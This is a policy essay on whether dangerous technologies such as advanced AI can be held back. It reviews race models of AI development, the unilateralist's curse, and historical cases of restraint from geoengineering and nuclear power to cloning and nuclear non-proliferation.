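In the self-harm game, the technology hurts whoever builds it, and each state is better off refraining whatever its rival does. Neither state needs a treaty or trust in the other to refrain.

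Competition forces states to build the technology only if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game they might well build it, but they could avoid that by convincing each other that they would refrain. Even a prisoner's dilemma can change, since with these payoffs any penalty for building greater than 1 makes refraining the better choice.

Repetition can also help states refrain. Suppose each state refrains until the other builds, and then builds in every later round. Neither state then gains by building first, as long as the chance of another round is at least one in four. This only works if each state can see what the other is doing, and if the first builder doesn't gain so much power that it can disregard the next round.

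### A machine that ruins its maker

Which strategic game two states are in depends on facts about the technology, such as how dangerous it is, and on what the states believe about those facts. Grace argues that people who call AI development an arms race have skipped the question of which game it is. If an AI would probably destroy everyone, including its maker, nobody has an economic incentive to build it, though somebody might still do so by mistake.

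She illustrates this with a game in which each player owns ten units of wealth and building costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes the other's ten. She then adds a chance, d, that everything is destroyed if anyone builds, and works through the game with d at 0, 50% and 100%. Her payoffs also imply the values of d at which the game changes. If the rival refrains, building has an expected gain of 9 − 20d and refraining gains nothing, so building is better only when d is below 45%. If the rival builds, a player expects to lose 1 + 10d by building too and 10 by refraining, so building is better when d is below 90%. The players are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma when d is below 45%, an assurance game when it is between 45% and 90%, and a self-harm game when it is above 90%.

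Grace says that the numbers are invented, and that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times what the research costs. If each player lost 100 units from destruction instead of 10, the game would stop being a prisoner's dilemma once the risk passed about 8%. The 90% threshold would stay where it was, because a rival who builds exposes everyone to the catastrophe anyway, at least if a second builder adds no further risk. A worse catastrophe therefore gives a player more reason to hold back only if the other player does too.

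Grace herself considers the objection that people act on the risk they believe in, which may not be the real one. Developers might be stubbornly wrong about the danger, or they might care more about a scientific triumph now than about later harms. One such player can be enough to start a race. Suppose that in her game one government puts the risk at 10% and the other puts it at 60%. The first builds. The second, seeing this, also prefers to build, because by its own estimate it would lose 7 by joining in and 10 by refraining. So they race, even if the second government is right about the risk.

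This is a good reply to anyone who expects self-interest to prevent disaster. But anyone who makes it gives up the claim that the technology's value forces people to build it. In this account, people build it because they misjudge the risk, and evidence and argument might correct that mistake.

### When the most optimistic person decides

A single optimist can also decide for everyone when the people involved aren't competing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several actors who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some irreversible step alone. Each estimates the value of the step, with some error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive, so the step happens if even one estimate is positive.

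If the true value V is negative and F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one of N independent actors wrongly goes ahead is:

P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

If a step's true value is −1 and the errors in actors' estimates of it have a standard deviation of 1, a single actor would wrongly take it 16% of the time. The chance that somebody takes it rises to about 50% with four actors and 97% with twenty. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action, because the group acts on its highest estimate instead of its average one.

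Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so, but it took only one who thought a few rabbits would do little harm. They also imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead.

They advise each actor to be more cautious when others could also act. Anyone about to go ahead alone should ask why nobody else has, since the most likely explanation may be that they have overestimated the benefit. In one example with four actors, each should proceed only if the estimated benefit is greater than one standard deviation of the error. This works only if the actors follow the advice, and a reckless one probably won't.

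The unilateralist's curse strengthens the case for inevitability most when a technology is cheap and many people can make it. The effect is weaker when only a few organisations have the money and equipment, or when the actors make the same mistakes because they read the same evidence and talk to each other. If their errors were identical, twenty actors would be no more likely to go ahead than one.

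The curse also depends on anyone being allowed to act alone. When everyone has to agree, as the five permanent members of the UN Security Council must for most resolutions, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group may reject things it should do.

### How a race affects safety

Even if competition ensures that somebody will build the technology, how carefully they build it may depend on the kind of race they are in. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The teams also feel some enmity, e, towards each other. At e = 0 a team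 doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also raises the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en). If that formula gives more than 1, teams choose full safety. So teams take fewer precautions when there are more of them (higher n), when they dislike each other more (higher e), or when cutting corners matters more than ability (lower μ).

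Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In this model, a race is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Openness, which people often hope will calm a race, makes it more dangerous because teams that are weak or have a rival close behind can see that cutting corners may decide the outcome. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, although there are exceptions when each team knows only its own capability. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. With five teams that know nobody's capability, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from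 60% to 20%.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, e, up to a maximum of 1. This supports Amodei's idea that a lead over autocracies could allow more caution. But if withholding chips doubled both the lead and the enmity, the leader would be no more careful than before.

The model assumes that every team competes, so it can't show that a race is inevitable. It also leaves out the possibility that one team's safety work could help another. Grace built a rough model that includes this, and found a case in which a player should put everything into safety even though its rival puts everything into speed. The player gives up a 50% chance of winning, but half the benefit of its safety work reaches the rival. In this case, making the certain winner safer is worth more than an even chance of winning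 an unsafe race. Grace doesn't consider the model very accurate, and with other numbers the player should race, but Grace's model shows that racing may not be the best response even when a rival is certain to build.

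## Which valuable civilian technologies have been held back?

Barnett and colleagues base their forecast partly on restrictions that failed, such as Britain's ban on exporting machinery. A list of failures can't show how often restrictions work. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, looked for successes. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of possible harm to others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then studied the promising ones. Because they were looking for restraint, their cases can show that it happens and how it works, but not how common it is.

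AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) is a series of three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger on solar geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. His colleague Korzekwa drew general lessons from them in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023). There are three more cases in biology: human cloning, gene-edited babies, and the pause in genetic engineering that scientists called in the 1970s.

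### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The most discussed method is to spray fine particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. No government has tried it, although Heninger puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the benefit to the world at $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.

Most of the resistance to geoengineering came from climate scientists. Until 2006 they had a taboo against writing about it, and journals published one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel-winning atmospheric chemist, published one, and by 2009 there were more than fifty a year. Opponents turned their attention to stopping outdoor experiments. According to Heninger, most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, the UN climate panel's reports don't recommend experiments, and public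 funders follow the reports.

Campaigners and local officials stopped some of the experiments that did get funding. Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* describes how, from 2015, Harvard researchers planned to release chalk particles from a balloon and watch how they spread. Indigenous groups and environmental organisations stopped a test flight over Sweden, and Harvard gave up the project in 2024. That year, the city council of Alameda, California, learned from the *New York Times* about a test that sprayed sea salt to brighten clouds, and halted it. Such experiments are tiny. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* gives the example of releasing about a kilogram of particles, far less than an aeroplane emits on one flight.

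As Korzekwa points out, the opposition is partly circular, because opponents object that nobody has shown the method to be safe, and nobody can show that without research. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) reports a defense of the opposition by Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues, who argue that no small test could reveal what geoengineering would do to the climate, while a test large enough to reveal it would impose the very risks in question. They are right that testing a kilogram of chalk can't show what will happen to the monsoon. But it could show whether the particles clump together or damage ozone, and a bad result would be a reason to drop the material.

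The trillions also overstate the temptation, because they are the whole world's gain and no single actor would receive them. Heninger estimates that a large country would see a net gain of roughly $10 billion a year. A coastal city could build sea walls for the same money or less, and an oil company would gain little. Korzekwa says this uncertainty about who would gain is the biggest reason to doubt that the three case studies show strong resistance to temptation. The objection explains fairly well why nobody has deployed geoengineering. It doesn't explain the lack of experiments, since a country that might gain $10 billion a year has good reason to spend a few million finding out whether it would.

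Private investors have since got round the taboo because they don't depend on grants. An American start-up, Make Sunsets, began releasing balloons of sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022 and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. After Mexico announced that it would ban the practice, the company moved to the United States, where it was still launching balloons in February 2026. By 2025 it had released about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide, whereas the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which cooled the world by about half a degree, released around 15 million. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reported in December 2026 that the company had thirteen months of cash left.

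Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, is more serious. *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar 2026) reports that the company has raised $75 million since 2023 and has designed silica particles half a micron wide. In 2023 it told investors that it might reach full-scale deployment by 2035 and earn about $1.5 billion a year, though it says those plans are out of date. It hopes to sell to governments, and analysts told Hiar that it would probably need at least the tacit acceptance of the United States and China. According to SRM360's *Stardust*, the company has no current plans for outdoor tests.

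Public money is arriving too. Britain's research agency ARIA has awarded £57 million for work on cooling the planet, including a few small outdoor experiments, although ARIA says none will take place in Britain before late 2027. In October 2026 more than 250 people attended a summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik, which Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) described as a hesitant coming-out party for the field. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) argues that states and companies increasingly pursue these technologies for strategic advantage, which would add the competitive pressure that has so far been missing.

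Some American state legislators have also begun to oppose geoengineering. A University of Houston (2026) white paper counted 133 bills since 2023 to ban geoengineering, weather modification or both, and Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana have enacted bans. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* attributes many of the bills to misinformation, especially the false belief that aircraft trails come from a secret programme to poison people or control the weather.

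Restraint on geoengineering research is weakening, but restraint on deployment still holds. It may be sturdier than the unilateralist's curse suggests, since *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (Salata Institute, 2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the climate.

### Nuclear power

Countries have treated nuclear power very differently. France responded to the 1973 oil crisis by building reactors without a parliamentary debate, and now gets about 70% of its electricity from them. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94% of voters rejected them in 2011, just after the Fukushima accident. Germany got about a fifth of its electricity from reactors in 2010. After Fukushima, Angela Merkel's government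 decided to close them all, and the last three shut in April 2023.

The United States never banned nuclear power, but utilities have finished only two of the reactors they started after 1978. Heninger attributes this to safety rules that grew stricter year by year and often changed while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. He isn't sure whether activists planned this outcome or regulators had no reason to care if anyone built plants.

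Accidents clearly influenced public opinion, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the French learned of the same accidents and kept their reactors. In Germany, local protests had grown into a national movement and a Green Party decades before Fukushima, and no company had started building a new reactor since 1982. The accident gave an organised opposition the chance to get the reactors closed. Radiation from Fukushima was much less deadly than people feared. The Japanese government has attributed one death to it, and estimates of eventual cancers run from none to a few hundred.

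Korzekwa adds that opponents who prevent building can also hold back a technology more slowly, by keeping it expensive. The cost of a technology often falls by a constant fraction each time its total output doubles. If that fraction is 20%, ten doublings reduce the cost to 11% of the original, while an industry that stops after five stays at 33%. The higher cost then discourages further building. This probably explains only part of nuclear power's trouble, because costs also rose in France, though more gently, while the French were building dozens of reactors.

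Heninger's figures provide a test of Barnett and colleagues' objection that nuclear power had good substitutes. He supposes that reactors had replaced a fifth of American electricity generation, about 800 terawatt-hours a year, under rules that let utilities build as cheaply as in South Korea. Construction makes up about 80% of the cost of nuclear electricity, and South Korea builds for a quarter of the American price, so a cost of $150 per megawatt-hour would fall to about $60. After comparing this and other estimates with fossil fuel prices, he assumes that nuclear power would be $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal and cost about the same as gas.

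| What reactors would replace | Saving on electricity per year | Climate damage avoided per year | Early deaths avoided per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | $16 billion | $30 billion | 20,000 |
| Natural gas | About nothing | $20 billion | 2,000 |

The objection is largely right about the utilities. With gas available, they would have saved almost nothing by building reactors, and nobody made them pay for the deaths or climate damage from fossil fuels. But it is wrong about society, for which fossil fuels were a poor substitute. Governments are supposed to protect their citizens from air pollution, and they still rejected nuclear power.

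Germany's phase-out of nuclear power also did harm. Heninger cites an estimate that closing the first half of its reactors raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year, caused $1.8 billion of climate damage, and killed 1,100 people a year through air pollution. Avoiding nuclear waste and accident risk was worth about $0.2 billion. The phase-out is one of the clearest examples of successful restraint, but on these figures it was a serious mistake.

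People still dispute whether American radiation rules are too strict. The rules assume that any dose, however small, carries a proportionate risk of cancer. Korzekwa's impression is that most scientists don't support this model. In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) answer the model's critics and argue that governments are undermining nuclear safety rules to power AI.

By 2026 several countries were turning back to nuclear power. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025, and Italy's government drafted a law to allow reactors again. Japan restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, in early 2026. American regulators have cleared the Palisades plant in Michigan to reopen, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, where another reactor partly melted down in 1979. Heinberg (2026), in *Small Modular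 Nuclear Reactors are a Dead End*, opposes the new designs but reports that far more Americans approve of nuclear power than ten or twenty years ago, and that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 left governments desperate for other sources of energy. Germany, however, has not reopened any plants, and Taiwan closed its last reactor in 2025.

### Infecting volunteers to test a vaccine

Researchers usually test a vaccine by giving it to thousands of people, giving thousands more a placebo, and waiting to see who falls ill. A human challenge trial is much quicker because researchers deliberately expose a few dozen vaccinated volunteers to the disease. During the covid pandemic, 38,000 people offered to take part in one, but researchers in Britain did not infect the first volunteers until March 2021, after regulators had approved several vaccines.

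Heninger estimates that challenge trials could have brought vaccines two months sooner, since such trials take two months and the final trials of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines took about four. He spreads the pandemic's losses in the United States, $10–22 trillion and 1.1–1.4 million deaths, evenly over 25 months, which puts two months at $0.8–1.8 trillion and roughly 100,000 deaths. The death estimate is very uncertain, because comparing American deaths in the years before and after the vaccine gives him only about 20,000.

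He blames the lopsided incentives of ethics boards. American hospitals and universities have had to submit research on people to such boards since the 1970s, after scandals including the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. A board that approves a trial in which someone dies can expect public disgrace, but it gets little credit for approving a trial that saves thousands. Nobody blames it for the people who die because it refused a trial. It doesn't have to justify a refusal, and researchers can't appeal.

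This is a plausible account of why such boards are cautious in general, but it doesn't fit the covid case well, because the companies and the US National Institutes of Health made their own decisions about challenge trials and no ethics board had to overrule them. Rosenheck (2022) describes these decisions in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*. Pfizer and Moderna told Congress in July 2020 that they had no intention of running challenge trials, because their ordinary trials were about to start. Johnson & Johnson paid for a strain of the virus in case infections became too rare for an ordinary trial, but infections stayed common, so it didn't need the strain. The National Institutes of Health also prepared a strain, with no real intention of using it.

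Rosenheck also doubts that challenge trials would have saved much time, and Heninger's figures support him. Heninger estimates a two-month saving by assuming that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020. Yet he writes that preparation usually takes 12 to 18 months, and at best eight, because scientists must grow the virus to medical standards and find a safe dose. If they had started in January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and taken eight months, a two-month trial would have ended in November, the month Pfizer announced its results. Heninger also considers exposing volunteers directly to people with covid to avoid the preparation, which might have saved six months, but he calls this very speculative. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a more optimistic study, which put the saving at one to eight months.

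It is also unclear how strong the incentive to launch earlier was. Heninger thinks that Pfizer or Moderna could have made billions of dollars more by launching two months earlier. Korzekwa is less sure, because demand was not changing quickly and the companies might have sold about as many doses anyway.

The asymmetry of blame may have influenced the National Institutes of Health, where officials feared that one volunteer's death could damage public trust in vaccines. By the time the British team applied for approval, it estimated that a healthy young volunteer had only a 1 in 250,000 chance of dying. Challenge trials for other diseases are fairly routine. Medical Xpress (2023) cites a review that found 308 of them between 1980 and 2021, with 15,046 volunteers, and the reviewers found no deaths, according to Reason's *It's OK To Let People Take Risks for Medical Science*. The covid case was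 therefore a delay in one use of an accepted method. By 2022, officials including Anthony Fauci, who had called challenge trials a "Plan C or D" in 2020, were suggesting them for future coronavirus vaccines.

### A pause that ended in rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new toxin genes or DNA from tumour viruses. Laboratories appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for experiments judged riskier. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into guidelines for the laboratories it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as the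 feared accidents did not happen.

The main pause lasted about seven months. Asilomar shows that a profession can stop work on request, at least when the field is small, most laboratories depend on the same public funders and nobody yet has a product to sell. The pause also let biologists put safety rules in place before an industry existed to resist them. But Asilomar is not evidence that people can prevent a technology, because by 1978 scientists working with a new company, Genentech, had made human insulin in bacteria.

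Scientists have tried to use the same method earlier in a technology's development. In December 2024, 38 researchers, some of whom had worked towards creating "mirror" bacteria, asked colleagues not to make them. These bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. Nobody yet knows how to make one, so researchers would give up much less by stopping now than after companies had formed around the work.

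### Cloned and edited children

Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Thirty years later, nobody has shown that they have cloned a human. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect, announced a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced evidence. Dozens of countries ban human cloning. The United States has no federal law against it, but several states ban it, and the Food and Drug Administration says anyone who wanted to try would need its permission.

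Biological obstacles, as well as the law, have held back human cloning. Dolly was the only lamb to come from 277 reconstructed eggs. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys from fetal cells in 2018, they transferred 79 embryos into 21 females and got two healthy infants. A doctor who tried this with women could expect many miscarriages and probably some dying babies. Researchers also lost their main medical reason for cloning human embryos after 2006, when Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory found a way to turn ordinary adult cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells.

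Barnett and colleagues' explanation, that cloning offers no quick advantage, is mostly right. Some people would surely pay for a clone, as they already do for pets and polo ponies, but a government that cloned its best scientists would wait at least twenty years for any benefit, and its rivals would lose nothing by abstaining. Cloning is therefore a weak test of whether restraint can survive competition. A technology with military uses, such as nuclear weapons, would be a harder test. Their other reply, that one generation is too short a trial, is less convincing. People who wanted to prevent human cloning in 1997 have had what they wanted for three decades, and most policymakers plan no further ahead than that.

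One scientist has already broken the restraint on heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. Scientists around the world condemned him, partly because doctors can already prevent a father from passing on HIV and partly because the edits were imprecise and might not have worked. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000.

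He Jiankui's experiment shows that a rule against a fairly inexpensive procedure can't stop every individual. The rule may still have deterred others, since fertility clinics did not rush to copy him. China made it a crime to implant edited embryos, and more than seventy countries forbid heritable editing. In the United States, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration since 2015 from considering any application to try it.

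Despite that restraint, at least three American start-ups, Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, were planning to work on embryo editing by late 2025. Preventive alone had raised about $30 million, from backers including Sam Altman. All of them would still need a country willing to let a doctor implant an edited embryo. They also have to compete with embryo testing, which already lets most couples who carry a genetic disease choose a healthy embryo from several. Editing would offer much more than testing to parents who want a taller or cleverer child, but those traits depend on thousands of genes, most with tiny effects, and nobody can yet edit so many safely.

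### When the temptation grows

Supporters of the inevitability thesis can point out that several of these restraints weakened as the technology became more valuable or harder to do without. Geoengineering gained respectability as the world approached 1.5°C of warming, and governments returned to nuclear power when energy grew scarce and data centres needed more of it. If restraint lasts only while demand is weak, it offers little reassurance about a technology that everybody wants.

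But these restraints have weakened slowly and selectively. Italy has gone without nuclear power for more than thirty-five years. The restraints have not all weakened in the same way, because they depend on different people. A professional taboo works through reputations and grants, so it can collapse when one eminent scientist defies it, as Crutzen did, and it has little effect on a company with its own investors. A licensing system is harder to evade, since a company can't build a reactor in secret or sell its electricity without permission. Stardust can design particles freely, but it still needs a government to buy them.

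Licensing has the opposite fault of sometimes continuing to block a technology after the reasons for doing so have weakened. Korzekwa is impressed that regulators can hold back technologies worth many billions of dollars, and attributes this partly to their sharing the blame for failures but not the rewards of success. The same incentive leads them to refuse useful technologies along with dangerous ones. Officials would have less reason to refuse useful ones if they had to publish an estimate of the losses from each refusal, including deaths.

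## Can a technology that gives a decisive advantage be held back?

A believer in inevitability can grant that regulators held back nuclear power and that nobody has cloned a person. Barnett and colleagues say the real test is a technology with "unique, irreplaceable capabilities". Combined with their conclusion about quick and overwhelming advantages, this sets three conditions. The advantage must come soon enough to matter to the people deciding, it must be so large that a rival without it is in trouble, and no substitute can do the job nearly as well.

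The test is reasonable, because we learn little from cases where people gave up something they hardly wanted. But it has to apply to failures of control as well as successes. If cloning doesn't count as a success because its payoff is slow, then a failure to control another technology with a slow payoff doesn't count either.

### Presses, spinning machines and encryption

European rulers wanted to use printing themselves. The Catholic Church was one of Gutenberg's first customers, ordering printed indulgences. Most rulers therefore tried to control what printers published rather than ban printing. Francis I of France went furthest, banning all printing in January 1535 after Protestants put up posters attacking the Mass, but he backed down within weeks.

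Censorship worked badly in France, where smugglers brought in Protestant books from Geneva. It worked rather well in Spain, where a law of 1558 threatened dealers in forbidden books with death and the Inquisition soon destroyed the country's few Protestant circles. It is hard to tell how much of that success came from licensing and how much from burnings.

Printing also fails the proponents' own test, because its advantage to a state was slow. The Ottoman Empire had almost no printing in Arabic script until 1727, more than two and a half centuries after Gutenberg, and for much of that time it was one of the strongest powers in the world. (Historians dispute whether the sultans banned such printing or whether there was simply little demand for it.)

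Britain's controls on machinery are a better example, since spinning machines gave their owners a large commercial advantage within a few years. Until 1824, Parliament forbade skilled workers to take their trades abroad, and from 1774 to 1843 it restricted exports of textile machinery. These laws often failed. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English cotton mill, memorised the machines, sailed to America in 1789, and was spinning cotton in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. Richard Arkwright had opened his first water-powered mill in 1771, so the Americans were about nineteen years behind. Earlier American attempts had failed for lack of people who understood the machines, the shortage that the ban on emigration was meant to create.

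American controls on encryption lasted longer than Barnett and colleagues suggest. The government had treated encryption as a munition since the Cold War and did not lift most of the export limits until 2000. The Clipper chip, a device announced in 1993 that would have let officials with a warrant unscramble calls, did collapse quickly. Barnett and colleagues also write that the government prosecuted developers, but it dropped its investigation of the best-known one, Phil Zimmermann, in 1996 without charging him. His free encryption program had spread abroad. The controls had some lasting effect, since in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak keys once required for export. Still, people abroad got strong encryption, and American companies lobbied hard against rules that handed sales to foreign competitors.

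In all these cases, governments wanted the technology and tried to control who else could have it or what they did with it. The failures are evidence about whether governments can stop a technology from spreading, but little evidence about whether anyone could have prevented its invention. The controls failed because the technology was easy to copy. Slater had memorized the design, and software costs nothing to duplicate.

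### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are by far the clearest historical example of a technology that gives a decisive advantage. With a nuclear bomb, one aircraft could do damage that had previously taken hundreds.

The United States and Britain built the atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would do so first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators in Europe had found that the Germans were nowhere near a weapon. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, but almost everyone else carried on. In peacetime a government might have waited years before spending $2 billion on an unproven weapon. But some government would very likely have built one eventually, because physicists in several countries understood by 1939 that a bomb might be possible.

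In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority and to give up its own bombs once the controls were running. The Soviet Union refused. Carl Robichaud, in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, argues that neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a shared threat. The review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a related lesson, that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. In 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviets would have a bomb by 1950 at the earliest and most likely by mid-1953, but they tested one within months.

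The forecasters then made the opposite mistake. Robichaud cites a survey which found that the overwhelming majority of studies from 1949 to 1964 described the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries as inevitable. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making the bomb once it was physically able to. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned of 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and in *The President's News Conference* (1963) he said that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 "unless we are successful", though people often quote his warning as a failed prediction.

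A secret study that Kennedy had received a month earlier is easier to check, because it named countries. It listed eight more that might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China and Israel had it by then. According to Wellerstein's *Proliferation, Nuclear*, India tested a device in 1974 and South Africa built a small arsenal in the 1980s. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built a bomb, although all four are rich industrial countries.

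Estimates of the number of nuclear weapons programmes differ mainly because they define a programme differently. Maas estimates that governments undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38, and notes that they abandoned most of them. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, found that 31 countries at least explored the possibility, 17 launched a weapons programme (another summary of his paper gives 16), and ten acquired deliverable weapons. So about two-thirds of the countries that considered the bomb never acquired it, and most of those stopped before launching a programme. Of the countries that did launch one, about 60% succeeded.

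The spread of nuclear weapons has also slowed. The Diplomat's *Why Nuclear Weapons Don't Spread Quickly* (2013) counts seven countries that gained at least a basic nuclear capability in the three decades after Hiroshima, and only three since: Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. No country has joined them since North Korea's first test in 2006. South Africa dismantled its six warheads, which leaves nine nuclear states.

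### What stopped the others

Robichaud argues that most countries weighed the benefits and drawbacks of the bomb and decided against it. Governments reduced the benefits and increased the drawbacks, especially after India's nuclear test in 1974. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that did without nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed its allies' nuclear ambitions. Exporters agreed on a list of nuclear equipment that they would sell only under international inspection. Countries that tried to build a weapon risked sanctions or military attack. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007.

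The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty lets its five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons for the time being, in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. The other members, now part of a total of 191 parties, promise not to acquire any. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, which marked a boundary without stopping anyone from crossing it. He thinks the norm the treaty helped establish may have mattered more than sanctions or guarantees, because most governments came to see little use in owning the bomb.

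Scholars dispute how much the treaty itself achieved. Sceptics say it changes little, because most of the countries that sign it didn't want a bomb anyway. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* replies that inspections discourage cheating by making it easier to detect. It acknowledges that this effect is hard to prove, because a deterred government does nothing anyone can observe. No country has built a weapon while under the treaty's inspections, and North Korea left the treaty three years before its first test.

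Iraq nearly became an exception to that record. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a weapon design and 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, when 25 is enough for a bomb. Iraq may have been less than a year from a test when the war, fought over Kuwait, stopped it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the inspections, then began looking for undeclared sites as well as checking declared ones. So the restraint depended partly on luck, but governments also learned from their mistakes.

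Fear that nuclear weapons would spread may have helped to limit their spread. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that governments worried from the start that civilian reactors would lead to bombs, and so adopted policies that made a secret weapons programme beside a civilian one easier to detect and sanctions more costly for the country running it. Forecasters in 1960 may have been fairly accurate about what would have happened if nobody had acted.

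### The nuclear regime in 2026

The restraint is under more strain now than it has been for decades. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that the nine nuclear states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February. In May the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence and Iran rejected it. Iran also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

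In September, Western powers moved to report Iran to the UN Security Council for breaching the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (Reuters, *Factbox-What is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?*, 2026). By November, Iran's legislators were debating whether to leave the treaty (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). Ten days later, the chairman of their national security committee said they were ready to pass an exit law as an emergency measure (NEWSru.co.il, *Iran's parliament is ready to pass an emergency law on leaving the treaty*, 2026). Other governments may conclude that nuclear weapons keep North Korea safe and would have kept Iran from being bombed.

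American promises of protection are also less certain than they were. SIPRI's director lists America's worsening relations with its allies among the main causes of insecurity. So far, those allies have mostly looked for another protector and have not started nuclear programmes of their own. Germany and several other European states are interested in French protection, and a SIPRI researcher told DW that nuclear policy in Finland and Sweden has changed drastically since 2022. These countries now rely more on other states' nuclear weapons.

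### What the nuclear case proves

The nuclear case supports both sides because they make different claims. The proponents are right that somebody will build a decisive weapon. Two rivals built the bomb within about four years of each other, and diplomacy did nothing to prevent it. Efforts to limit the size of arsenals were also much less successful than efforts to limit the number of countries that had them. Robichaud writes that the superpowers still had 57,000 nuclear weapons between them when the Cold War ended.

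But proponents are largely wrong that competition punishes anyone who abstains. Japan, Germany and Canada declined the bomb and became rich and fairly secure. American protection was important to all three, but Sweden also declined the bomb and had no formal alliance, and Argentina and Brazil both had nuclear programmes and gave up on the bomb. And if an ally's promise can substitute for the most powerful weapon ever made, very few technologies are irreplaceable, since diplomacy can provide a substitute even when engineering can't.

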